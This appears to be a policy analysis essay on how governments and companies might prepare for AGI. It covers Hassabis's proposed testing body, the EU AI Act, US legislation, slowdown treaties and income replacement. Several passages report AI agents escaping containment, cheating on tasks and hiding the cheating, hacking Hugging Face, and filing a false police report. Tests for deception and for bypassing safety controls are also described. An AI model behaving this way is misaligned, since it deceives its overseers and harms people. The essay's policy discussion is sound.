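The best argument that society is unprepared requires no assumptions about AGI. Existing models have exposed failures that experts knew how to prevent. A known flaw in software behind most of the web went unfixed for two years, and the AI-assisted attacks the NCSC describes succeed against organisations that neglected basic precautions. Better AI will find more such failures.

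Many preparations also take longer than Hassabis's forecast allows. Replacing the old computer systems behind public services takes several years, as does setting up a new kind of benefit, and the period he forecasts for AGI begins in less than two. Starting too late could leave millions of people without an income, which is worse than wasting some money by starting too early. Hassabis would object that a badly designed rule can also do harm, but that objection is weaker against training more testers or paying people to maintain PHP.

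The opposing case rests on how slowly organisations change, an argument Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan make about AI in general. Four years after ChatGPT appeared, 25.0% of US business establishments use AI, according to Census Bureau figures cited by Lichtenberg, and growth has slowed among those with fewer than ten employees. Businesses that use AI also seem far from replacing people with it. Wilkins mentions a report by the analytics company ActivTrak that people who use AI in their jobs work 90 minutes a day longer than those who don't, though busy people may be more likely to use it. If job losses come gradually, governments can see which occupations need help and design support for them, rather than guess now.

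This is a good argument about work, but it has weaknesses. Adoption is slow, but it is 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses themselves predicted six months earlier. If companies delay layoffs until a recession, slow adoption could still end in sudden job losses. An AGI that could do a whole job might also need less reorganisation than a tool that does parts of it.

The argument is much weaker in the other areas. AI companies use their new models before anyone else does, so slow adoption by customers gives them no extra time to make those models safe. It gives governments more time to write labour policy, but not to test the next model, because the company decides when to release it.

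Slow adoption by firms doesn't slow attackers. A criminal group can start using a new model the day it gets access, because it has no regulator to satisfy or staff to retrain. The habits that delay adoption also weaken defence, because they delay other changes, including security fixes. A hospital that takes five years to adopt an AI assistant may keep its staff employed during that time, but if it takes a month to fix a flaw in its website, attackers as fast as those in July will be able to exploit the flaw for all but the first 90 minutes of that month.

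## What Hassabis himself proposes

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis called on the United States to create a standards body that would test frontier models before their release. He posted the essay on X on 14 July 2026, three months before his forecast, while he was still chief executive of Google DeepMind. It is his fullest account of how people should use what he calls the "precious window before AGI arrives".

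Hassabis describes a commercial and geopolitical race in which AI is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it. He is confident that people can solve the technical risks if they give themselves enough time. "Currently, as a field and as a wider society, we aren't doing that," he writes. This is a stronger warning than his remark at Stanford that "We don't have long to prepare", because he also criticizes what people have done so far.

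Hassabis's July essay may also explain why Ukrainian and Chinese accounts of the Journal's profile disagreed in October about whether he faulted researchers or the public for the lack of preparation. In the essay, he faulted both. He ended it by asking what economic models and values people will need after AGI, and how the human condition might change. The Chinese account lists similar concerns, so either Hassabis repeated himself to the Journal or the writer drew on the essay.

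### How the standards body would work

Hassabis models the new body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices US brokerage firms. The industry pays for FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. Hassabis likewise wants AI companies to pay most of the new body's costs, because it would need top experts and enough computing power for large-scale tests. He gives no budget and doesn't say which federal agency would be in charge.

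In the essay, he writes only that the board should include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said that independent members should have a majority. He suggested Turing Award winners, alongside people from industry and government.

The body would first set thresholds on a group of benchmarks to decide which models to cover. Any model that reached them would count as "Frontier-class", while less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. A very powerful model built by a small company would therefore be covered, but the thresholds would need frequent revision. For example, a threshold of 50% on ARC-AGI-3 would have covered no models in August 2026 and the best models of three companies by mid-November.

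The tests would measure how much a model could help with cyberattacks, biological threats and other serious dangers. Tests of AI agents would check for deception and attempts to bypass safety controls. The body would also assess whether developers followed good practices, such as watermarking AI-generated images and keeping a model's reasoning readable to people. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would help with tests related to national security.

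Hassabis suggests updating the tests about every three months at first. That schedule is ambitious, given that Britain's AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy. Developers would help design the early tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

The body's powers would grow in stages.

| Stage | What frontier developers would do | What Hassabis leaves open |
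|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review | Share each model up to 30 days before release | What follows if a model does badly |
| Compulsory test | Pass before deploying a model in the US | Who decides that the tests are reliable enough, and by when |
| Slowdown | Hold back development together if the danger demands it | Who would order it, and how anyone would check |
| International standards | Follow standards that countries have agreed on | Which countries would join, and who would enforce the standards |

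The words "up to" make 30 days a maximum, so a company could hand over a model two days before release and still follow the proposal as written. The slowdown would also be harder to arrange than the essay suggests, because competitors that agree to hold back products risk breaking US antitrust law. The body would probably need explicit authority from the government.

Hassabis writes that the framework "could" cover open models and foreign ones, but doesn't explain how. A US body could stop a company from selling a model to Americans, but once a developer abroad has published a model's weights, anyone can download and copy them. This is a large gap by his own account, since he told Axios that within 18 months, or by January 2028, dangerous hacking abilities and far graver biological and nuclear threats could exist in open models that no government controls.

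He wanted the body running within months, ideally by the end of 2026. Part of the urgency came from an episode in June, when the Trump administration used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". It is a good argument for his plan, because a company that knows the test in advance can prepare for it, and officials don't have to invent a procedure in an emergency.

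### The warning in Dublin

Hassabis returned to these risks at the International AI Summit in Dublin on 14 October, a week before the Journal's profile. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning* (2026), he called recent hacks by AI agents "early warning shots" that had done limited damage because the systems "aren't that powerful yet". He said such incidents "could be" major in the next year or couple of years if people didn't do more to secure AI, but gave no probability. CR Hoy's *Presidente de Google DeepMind* (2026), which carries a report from the news agency AFP, also describes serious incidents as a possibility. Some later accounts said he had predicted a serious security incident within about two years unless standards rose, which is stronger than his own words.

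The incidents that had alarmed researchers included the break-in at Hugging Face and a case in which an Anthropic model sent the police a false report of a murder. Hassabis was probably too relaxed about the systems of the time. When he spoke, GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for almost six weeks. It was one of the two models that later broke into Zero Energy.

Hassabis proposes borrowing safety methods from biology and the nuclear industry, and The Irish Times took the headline of *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026) from this idea. The nuclear comparison implies much stricter rules than he proposes. A power company needs a licence to start a reactor, and inspectors keep checking the plant while it runs. Under Hassabis's plan, a company could train a frontier model and use it internally for months before showing it to anyone outside the company.

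### The DeepMind Institute

Google DeepMind has also created a place to discuss the questions about values and economics that Hassabis raised at the end of his essay. It launched the DeepMind Institute on 16 September to make complex research accessible to the public (Curi, 2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*). The institute publishes essays by researchers from Google and elsewhere. It has no role in testing models or approving their release.

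In one of its first essays, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue that developers should keep models' written reasoning readable so that people can check it for scheming and deception. Hassabis wants his standards body to look for the same thing. In another, Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas evaluate 11 policies for managing the economic disruption that AI may cause. Stephen Cave writes about which changes people should want from AGI, drawing on the failed utopias of the twentieth century.

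The institute isn't independent of Google. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) lists the institute's three directors as Hassabis, Shane Legg and James Manyika, who all hold senior jobs at Google or its parent company. Legg is also managing editor, so a Google executive has the final say over what it publishes. Neither the institute's home page nor the two launch reports mention a budget or an outside funder, so Google presumably pays for it.

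A notice on the institute's home page tells readers not to take the essays as Google's official view. Authors therefore have some freedom to disagree with the company, but Google hasn't committed itself to anything they propose. The notice also covers Hassabis's July essay, which the institute has republished, so his statement that frontier developers would share their models with a standards body isn't a promise on Google's behalf.

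The institute's independence also depends on how much freedom Google DeepMind keeps. In August three DeepMind engineers told Fortune that replacing Hassabis without appointing a new chief executive partly absorbed the lab into Google. One called it a "small step" in a longer trend. Whether the institute publishes an essay criticising Google's conduct will be a better test of its independence than its list of directors.

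### Whether he contradicts himself on regulation

In the October profile, Hassabis said that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", which Kanchwala found hard to reconcile with the Dublin warning. The Paper puts the remark in the context of his argument that governments that rush to legislate before people understand the technology will almost inevitably get the rules wrong. He was therefore criticizing hasty legislation rather than regulation in general.

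At Stanford, Hassabis also asked for "smart regulation" that is "fleet-footed" enough to keep up with AI, according to McDowell. In Dublin he wanted a certification process "proportionate with the risks" that could change quickly as the technology did. His proposals are consistent with having experts start testing models now and revise the tests as they learn, while legislators wait to write detailed rules.

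Hassabis's proposal still involves regulation, because it would keep a model off the US market until it passes a test. He wants that stage to follow "quickly" once the tests work. Experts would decide what the tests contain, but somebody would have to make the results legally binding. His remark to the Journal makes him sound more opposed to regulation than he is.

It is also a poor guide to the dangers he most wants tested. When a mistake can't be undone, as with the release of an open model that helps people make a biological weapon, a clumsy rule that mostly works would be better than waiting for a good one. Legislators can repeal a bad rule, and a needless 30-day delay costs a company only a month of sales. A bad rule can still be worse than none, since a weak test could reassure buyers that a dangerous model is safe, and a law that named a specific benchmark might be useless within a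 year.

### What his plan would leave unprotected

If Hassabis is right about AGI, compulsory testing could come too late. Suppose the standards body opened in January 2027 and took a year to show that its tests were reliable, and Congress then took another year to make them compulsory. The requirement would begin in January 2029, three months after his forecast window for AGI opens. Until then, testing would depend on companies' cooperation.

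The other serious gap is internal use, since companies use new models before their customers do. Hassabis's review is tied to release, so it might not apply to a model that a company kept for itself. He clearly sees the danger, because the same essay calls for safeguards to control systems that improve themselves. Requiring a review when training ends could close the gap. Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new model in its own research shows that a company can accept a delay at that point.

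The plan also does nothing for people who lose their jobs. Hassabis asks what new economic models would help everyone thrive, but his essay doesn't propose one. An AI system could pass every test he lists and still put millions of people out of work.

Voluntary cooperation has a mixed record. Fortune reported in August 2025 that British lawmakers had accused Google DeepMind of a "breach of trust" because its safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro was late. Hassabis was running the laboratory at the time, and he now wants to encourage practices such as publishing technical details of new models. AISI was able to test GPT-6.2 Astra before its November release, but spent only four days on it.

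The clearest case of a company accepting outside limits on a release is OpenAI's, and it did so under pressure. After the government froze Anthropic's models, OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners that officials had vetted, hoping to avoid the same treatment, Axios reports. OpenAI released the model publicly after negotiations and tests with the Commerce Department. This is evidence that companies cooperate when they expect something worse if they refuse, but not that they would keep cooperating if a rival were about to overtake them and the government had lost interest.

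Google has abandoned a voluntary limit before. Its 2018 AI principles ruled out weapons and surveillance, and in 2025 Hassabis co-wrote the post that removed those exclusions. The researcher Alex Turner resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026 after Google agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for any lawful purpose. Hassabis maintains that the laboratory's principles haven't changed. The 2018 promise was about how customers could use AI, so its removal is only indirect evidence about safety tests, but it shows that a company can withdraw a public commitment when its interests change.

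### Supporters and critics

Before publishing the essay, Hassabis briefed the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other AI companies. He told Axios that the administration's response was "very positive" and that the other leaders agreed in broad terms. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly welcomed the essay and said that everyone at the frontier now agreed that outsiders should test AI systems and turn what they learn into standards. Clark endorsed the general principle, but his chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a government agency with the power to block unsafe models, which goes further than Hassabis's first stage.

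The essay also reached people who don't follow AI policy. In a TechRadar opinion piece, Eric Hal Schwartz noticed a "tinge of nervousness" in Hassabis's usual enthusiasm and treated his call for regulation as a departure from his earlier essays.

Others have supported early regulation without replying to the essay. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about Google DeepMind, told the magazine of the British think tank Chatham House in September that the sooner governments regulate AI, the better (*We are at a moment of peril with AI*, 2026). He also thinks Europe will have to follow the United States' lead, which fits Hassabis's plan to start in the United States. Manyika's view fits the plan less well, since he told Curi that he doesn't know how to think about safety "on a country-by-country basis".

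Most of the published criticism came from people who think the plan is too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the danger of losing control of AI, was glad that Hassabis called this a pivotal moment but disappointed that he had no plan for when a test showed a model was dangerous. That criticism is fair for the voluntary stage. In the compulsory stage, a model that failed the test couldn't be sold in the US, though its developer would still have it.

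Soares also objected to Hassabis's comment that "even the experts disagree", because he thinks it hides that they disagree about whether the chance of total catastrophe is around 5% or at least 50%. Hassabis names cyberattacks, nuclear and biological threats and loss of control, but doesn't say how bad he thinks the worst outcome could be. A reader could finish the essay without realising that some experts fear extinction, and so have little reason to want anything stronger than voluntary tests.

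Aaron Scher, who wants an international treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, called the proposal "far too little too late". He doubted that the body could order a slowdown, check that companies were obeying and punish those that weren't. He and Eli Tyre, another critic, pointed out that the proposal might not cover models used only inside a company. This last criticism is the most damaging, because it holds even for someone who rejects a treaty and shares Hassabis's optimism.

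Scher also thought the remedy was out of proportion to the change Hassabis predicts, which is ten times the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. The economist Noah Smith calculated what this would mean if taken literally. US living standards rose about fivefold between 1870 and 1970, so ten times that effect in a tenth of the time would be a fiftyfold rise in ten years, or 48% growth a year. Hassabis's own summary at Stanford, a century of change in a decade, is milder and works out to about 17% a year, which would still be far outside the experience of any institution that now regulates technology.

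Two other critics objected to the choice of FINRA. Connor Leahy, who wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, argued against giving the industry any power to regulate itself. The forecaster Peter Wildeford thought the body would be better than nothing but warned of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it should control. The risk is real because AI companies would pay for the body, help design its first tests and employ many of the people qualified to work there. Secret tests and a board with an independent majority would reduce this risk, but the independent majority appears only in the interview.

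Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, made the opposite complaint. He compared AI to ordinary software and thought existing laws and incentives were enough. Existing law can punish a company after its product has harmed someone. That works for most software, but much less well when the harm is too large for any company to pay for.

Hassabis doesn't seem to have answered these critics individually. In Dublin he supported an international standards body, which is closer to what Scher wants than a purely American one, but insisted that it shouldn't hold back innovation. InternetUA reports that he hadn't signed a letter in which more than 400 scientists called for similar limits on AI. Microsoft president Brad Smith said more bluntly at the same summit that the industry needed laws and that some people in it had to get over their "allergy" to regulation.

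## What others want done before AGI arrives

Hardly anyone who reported Hassabis's October forecast called for a specific step in response. Dobler came closest by using the forecast to remind companies of their deadlines under the European Union's AI Act. 24matins asked whether people were ready but proposed nothing. The Paper mentioned Hassabis's wish for workable solutions but quoted no solutions from anyone else.

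The fuller proposals come from people responding to other events, especially the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. Hassabis's dates are still useful for judging whether a proposed measure would be working in time, since his forecast window opens in October 2028 and closes in October 2029.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act already requires all developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Stricter rules apply to models that may pose "systemic risks", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), their developers must address dangers including cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

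These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model and order changes. It can also make a company withdraw a model from the market, according to Yicai's Chinese report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). The largest fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, or roughly $12 billion for Alphabet, which took in about $400 billion in 2025.

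The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timetable last updated on 21 October 2026, gives the remaining dates.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models, without fines |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement and fines for those developers; labels for chatbots and AI-generated media |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans, including on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent |
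| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices |

The last of these dates falls two months before the start of Hassabis's forecast window. Most companies that read Dobler's article will care about the 2027 and 2028 deadlines, because they use AI rather than build it. The AI Office can already enforce the rules that matter most for AGI.

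It probably doesn't have enough people to do so. Stan (2026) reported that the unit that would evaluate frontier models had 36 people. A team that small would struggle in a month like November, when it might have had to test new models from three companies at once. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations, but it also has to hear about problems in time. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company's blog post. The AI Office has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

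National governments are further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only 8 of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their point of contact. The technical standards are late too. The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023, and the European standards organisations published the first one in October 2026. The Commission hasn't yet requested any for general-purpose models, so their developers rely on a voluntary code of practice, which gives them less legal certainty than standards would.

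The law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act overregulates high-risk systems, and that when the EU amended it in 2026, it mostly gave itself more time. Her criticism is strongest for ordinary businesses, which can't easily comply with rules whose standards don't exist. It is weaker for the few companies that build frontier models, because they have the money and expertise to test them.

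The Act will also have taken more than seven years to go from the Commission's proposal in 2021 to applying in full. At that speed, a similar law started now would fully apply in 2034. However, the EU added the chapter on general-purpose models during negotiations, and that chapter applied just over a year after the Act was published. A short law about a few companies could be ready much sooner than a general one.

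### State laws and the new US Congress

In the United States, states have acted first. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They must also regularly send the state a summary of any risks they find in their internal use of a model, because a test tied to release could miss those risks.

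New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, sets a shorter limit of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law requires developers to pass a test before releasing a model. California's largest fine is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for companies of this size, so the laws are more useful as a source of information than as a deterrent.

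Critics say 50 different sets of rules would slow American companies down. President Trump agrees, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The states can reply that Congress has offered nothing to replace those laws.

One federal bill would go much further than the state laws. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The Department of Energy would test advanced models, and a company that deployed one without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill would give the government the power that Hassabis wants to give, in stages, to an industry-funded standards body. If Congress doesn't pass the bill by 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

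They would have a more receptive audience in the new Congress. Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections and take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. These are the new Congress's quickest tools because they don't need the president's approval. A committee could demand a company's internal safety tests within weeks of taking office.

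Laws will be harder to enact. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged strong AI legislation much more likely after the election but noted that Trump would still have to sign it. Trump remains president until January 2029, about three months after Hassabis's forecast window opens. If he vetoed a bill, supporters would need two-thirds of both houses to override him.

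The government would then have to set up whatever the law created. After the financial crisis, Congress established the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and it opened a year later. At that speed, a testing agency would have to become law by October 2027 to open before the forecast window begins. An executive order would be faster, and Hassabis told Axios in May that it was time to "strike while the iron is hot". But the next president could easily revoke it.

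OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra illustrates the case for binding law. Jasper Jackson wrote in Transformer in September that the decision looked right but that OpenAI shouldn't have been the one to make it. A company under more financial pressure might have released the model, and nobody outside the company would have had the authority to stop it.

### Slowing or stopping development

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, is the most prominent scientist now asking for a slowdown. His September briefing, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, described agents that had escaped containment to cheat on tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide the cheating. He said these actions "would be crimes if committed by a human." Sam Altman and Dario Amodei also addressed the Council, and Bengio found their speeches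 very similar to his own.

People who want a slowdown disagree about what should end it. Amodei supports a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself, which would let development continue. Bengio says "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable", a standard hardly any powerful technology could meet if regulators took it literally. The Statement on Superintelligence, which Bengio and Hinton signed in October 2025, gives conditions that are easier to use. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support.

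That ban wouldn't directly prevent AGI, since superintelligence is a higher threshold. But a company that built AGI could use it for AI research, so the ban would have to take effect quickly, just when companies were most tempted to break it.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to enforce a halt. Members would limit the computing used to train a model, and inspectors would track AI chips to check compliance. Large data centres are hard to hide, which helps make the plan practical. Scher and colleagues concede that better training methods could weaken it, because developers would need fewer chips to build an equally capable model.

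Bengio also wants treaties. AFP's *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that he compares the guardrails AI needs to nuclear arms controls. He knows the comparison is only partly encouraging. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of the atomic bomb, but the plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force only in 1970. Governments moved much faster on the Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer and took effect in January 1989, about 16 months after countries signed it. But companies were already close to having substitutes for those chemicals, and nobody has a safe substitute for AGI.

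The usual objection to any slowdown is that China, or a less careful company, would build AGI first. Bengio rejects it because he thinks no country or company is ready to build such AI safely, so whoever built it first would lose control of it too. That is a good reply if he is right, but if the leading companies can keep their models under control, an American pause that China ignored would give up a real advantage. The objection is therefore a reason for a slowdown that both countries can verify, rather than for no slowdown.

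In *Big AI to humanity*, Matthew Butterick (2026), a lawyer who has sued AI companies over copyright, responds to a wave of newspaper opinion pieces, including one in the Wall Street Journal that called for a pause. He argues that stories about rogue AI designing a supervirus spread fear without pointing to realistic policies. But he accepts that AI agents are already breaking out of their containers, and such incidents do suggest specific rules, such as stopping work on a model until its developer can explain how it escaped.

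### Bengio's appeal to company staff

On 8 October, about two weeks before the Journal's profile, Bengio (2026) asked safety-minded employees to resign from the frontier companies. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* was addressed to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. As a warning, he described how he had played down his colleagues' concerns for years because he couldn't face the possibility that his life's work might do harm, and had changed his mind only after ChatGPT came out.

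He mainly argues that safety teams inside the companies aren't slowing the race enough, because their work can conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also doubts that governments will regulate in time. He says leaders including Altman, Amodei and Hassabis often speak about the danger but haven't done enough about it.

Bengio's alternative is LawZero, the non-profit laboratory he founded in Montreal in 2025. It is trying to build AI that is safe by design, starting with a system that makes honest predictions instead of pursuing its own goals. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it, and Bengio says he has a plan to raise billions more. He needs money and staff, so he stands to gain if people take his advice.

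The sum is small by the industry's standards; by September Anthropic was taking in that much in little more than a day. Critics of LawZero's approach fear it will arrive too late to matter, because frontier models are improving quickly and cost a lot to match.

Bengio acknowledges that employees have far more information and resources than outsiders, which is the best reason to stay. If everyone who worries about safety left, the people who worry least would decide whether to release the next model. OpenAI couldn't have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without staff willing to report bad results.

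Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join the independent evaluator METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. He thinks Anthropic had avoided an incident as serious as OpenAI's partly through luck.

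His choice answers part of the objection to Bengio's appeal, because an evaluator with inside experience knows which questions to ask and doesn't depend on the company for a salary. But METR still needs companies to give it access to their models, so it benefits from sympathetic people at those companies. Bengio's advice would do the most good if some safety researchers followed it and others stayed.

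### Resilience

Kapoor and colleagues say the most neglected defence against AI's risks is resilience, society's ability to withstand misuse and accidents. Making models behave as people intend is only one part of their programme. Their new organisation, STABL, plans to measure specific harms, study labour market disruption and propose institutional reforms.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) sorts such measures by whether they avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it or remedy the damage. For example, if gangs are using AI to lock hospitals' computers, police can avoid some attacks by arresting the gang members. A hospital can defend itself by installing security fixes promptly, and limit the damage by keeping offline copies of its records and practising how to work on paper. The hospital's own measures work regardless of which AI model the attackers use.

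Narayanan and Kapoor gave a longer list in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. It includes early warning systems, mandatory reporting of AI accidents, legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and more technical experts in government. They also want the people who defend computer systems to adopt AI faster. Most of these measures cost little, and several could start within a year.

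They are more sceptical of restricting who can have powerful models. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* replies to a writer who thinks AI is affecting the economy like an ordinary technology but still wants "extraordinary" measures, including limits on what companies can release. It describes the disadvantages of these measures and proposes forms of resilience that don't require them. It also asks why governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience. One likely reason is that voters don't notice successes, such as a hospital that stays open after an attack because somebody had updated its software.

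Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can buy valuable time, but object to treating delay as the goal. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, applies their argument to companies. He thinks approval chains and procurement rules now hold organisations back more than the limits of AI's abilities do, and that managers should work out which rules exist for a good reason.

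Neely also raises the main practical objection, that organisations that redesign their rules quickly often remove controls they later find they needed. He answers that AI tools will arrive anyway, and that people will then use them according to old habits. That is a fair point about office procedures, but hospitals, banks and power companies should be slower to remove controls, and could try new rules in one department before applying them everywhere.

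A more basic criticism is that resilience suits a milder future than the one Hassabis predicts. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens says Narayanan and Kapoor may well be right that work will still be recognisable in 2035. But she believes AI could change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology, and doubts their framework can accommodate this.

Resilience has this limit because a society can recover and learn from many hospital hacks, but not from a disaster that leaves nobody able to respond. Defences against cyberattacks and pandemics would make some catastrophes less likely, but they wouldn't restore control over a system that people could no longer switch off. Reducing that danger requires testing and limits on development before the system exists.

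### Replacing lost income

Economists had proposed ways to deal with automation long before the October forecast. The proposals differ mainly in whether they assume displaced workers will find other jobs.

Retraining makes that assumption. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, studied a US programme for people who had lost jobs to foreign competition. Those approved for help earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years than similar workers who were turned down, though the yearly advantage eventually disappeared. That is a good result for ordinary job losses, but retraining would be much less reliable if AI were becoming able to do the new job at the same time. Someone who began a two-year course today would finish just after the start of the period in which Hassabis expects AGI.

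Wage insurance also helps only workers who find a new job, but it works faster. When a displaced worker takes a job at lower wages, the government pays part of the difference. An American program for workers over 50 covered half the loss, up to $10,000 over two years. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) found that the program got people back to work sooner and raised their later earnings. Congress could revive it and lower the minimum age, which would help workers aged 35 and older, the group Goldman Sachs found was hurt most by AI layoffs.

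Neither policy helps much if AI can do nearly every job. Governments would then have to pay people whether or not they worked. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) tested such payments in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, giving 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years. Recipients worked about 1.3 hours less per week than people who received $50 a month. Critics of guaranteed income can cite this drop, but it was small and would matter less if AI did most of the work.

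Cost is the more serious objection. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, a tenth of the country's economic output. Replacing half of a typical full-time wage for only the roughly 15 million displaced workers implied by Goldman's estimate would cost about $465 billion a year.

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood suggest relying more on consumption taxes to replace the revenue that taxes on wages would no longer raise. If AI systems later used a large share of the economy's resources themselves, taxing what people buy would no longer raise enough, and governments would have to tax the systems. This two-stage approach is sensible because taxing AI too early could discourage useful investment, but if Hassabis's forecast is right, there might be little time between the stages.

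Altman prefers shared ownership. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), he proposed that large American companies give a national fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year, with a similar tax on land. Every adult citizen would receive a share of the fund, which he estimated could pay each of them about $13,500 a year after a decade. Payments of that size would have begun in 2031 at the earliest. Alaska has a smaller fund based on oil money, which voters approved in 1976 and which made its first payments in 1982.

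Emergency payments can be much quicker. In spring 2020 the US government began sending money to most households about two weeks after Congress approved it. A law could set in advance the size of the payments and the level of job losses that would trigger them. Officials need better information than companies' announcements to choose a sensible trigger. A cheap first step would be the proposal Hawley and the Democratic senator Mark Warner made in November 2025 that large employers report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor every quarter.

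### What could be ready in time

The estimates below assume that governments begin in early 2027. They are most uncertain for the steps that need agreement between political parties or countries.

| Step | Working by October 2028? | Working by October 2029? | Worth taking if the forecast is wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for frontier models | Yes, with more staff | Yes | Yes, because current models already cause harm |
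| EU rules for high-risk uses | Yes, unless the EU delays them again | Yes | Yes, once the standards exist |
| State reporting laws in the US | Yes, if they survive in court | Yes | Yes |
| Federal testing before release | Only if it becomes law by late 2027 | Probably, if it becomes law by mid-2028 | Yes, for cyberattacks and biological threats |
| Company limits on self-improvement | Yes, but voluntary | Yes, and possibly binding | Yes, if the delays are short |
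| Treaty to halt superintelligence | Unlikely | Possible, if talks start soon | Only if the danger is close to what its supporters fear |
| Safety research outside the companies | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Security fixes, backups and accident reports | Yes | Yes | Yes, because attacks are already rising |
| Quarterly reports of AI layoffs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wage insurance | Yes, if Congress revives the old scheme | Yes | Yes |
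| Emergency payments with a set trigger | Yes | Yes | Yes, for any deep recession |
| New taxes to replace those on wages | Unlikely | Possible | Only if wages keep shrinking as a share of income |
| National ownership fund | No | It could exist but pay little | Perhaps, as a way to share company profits |
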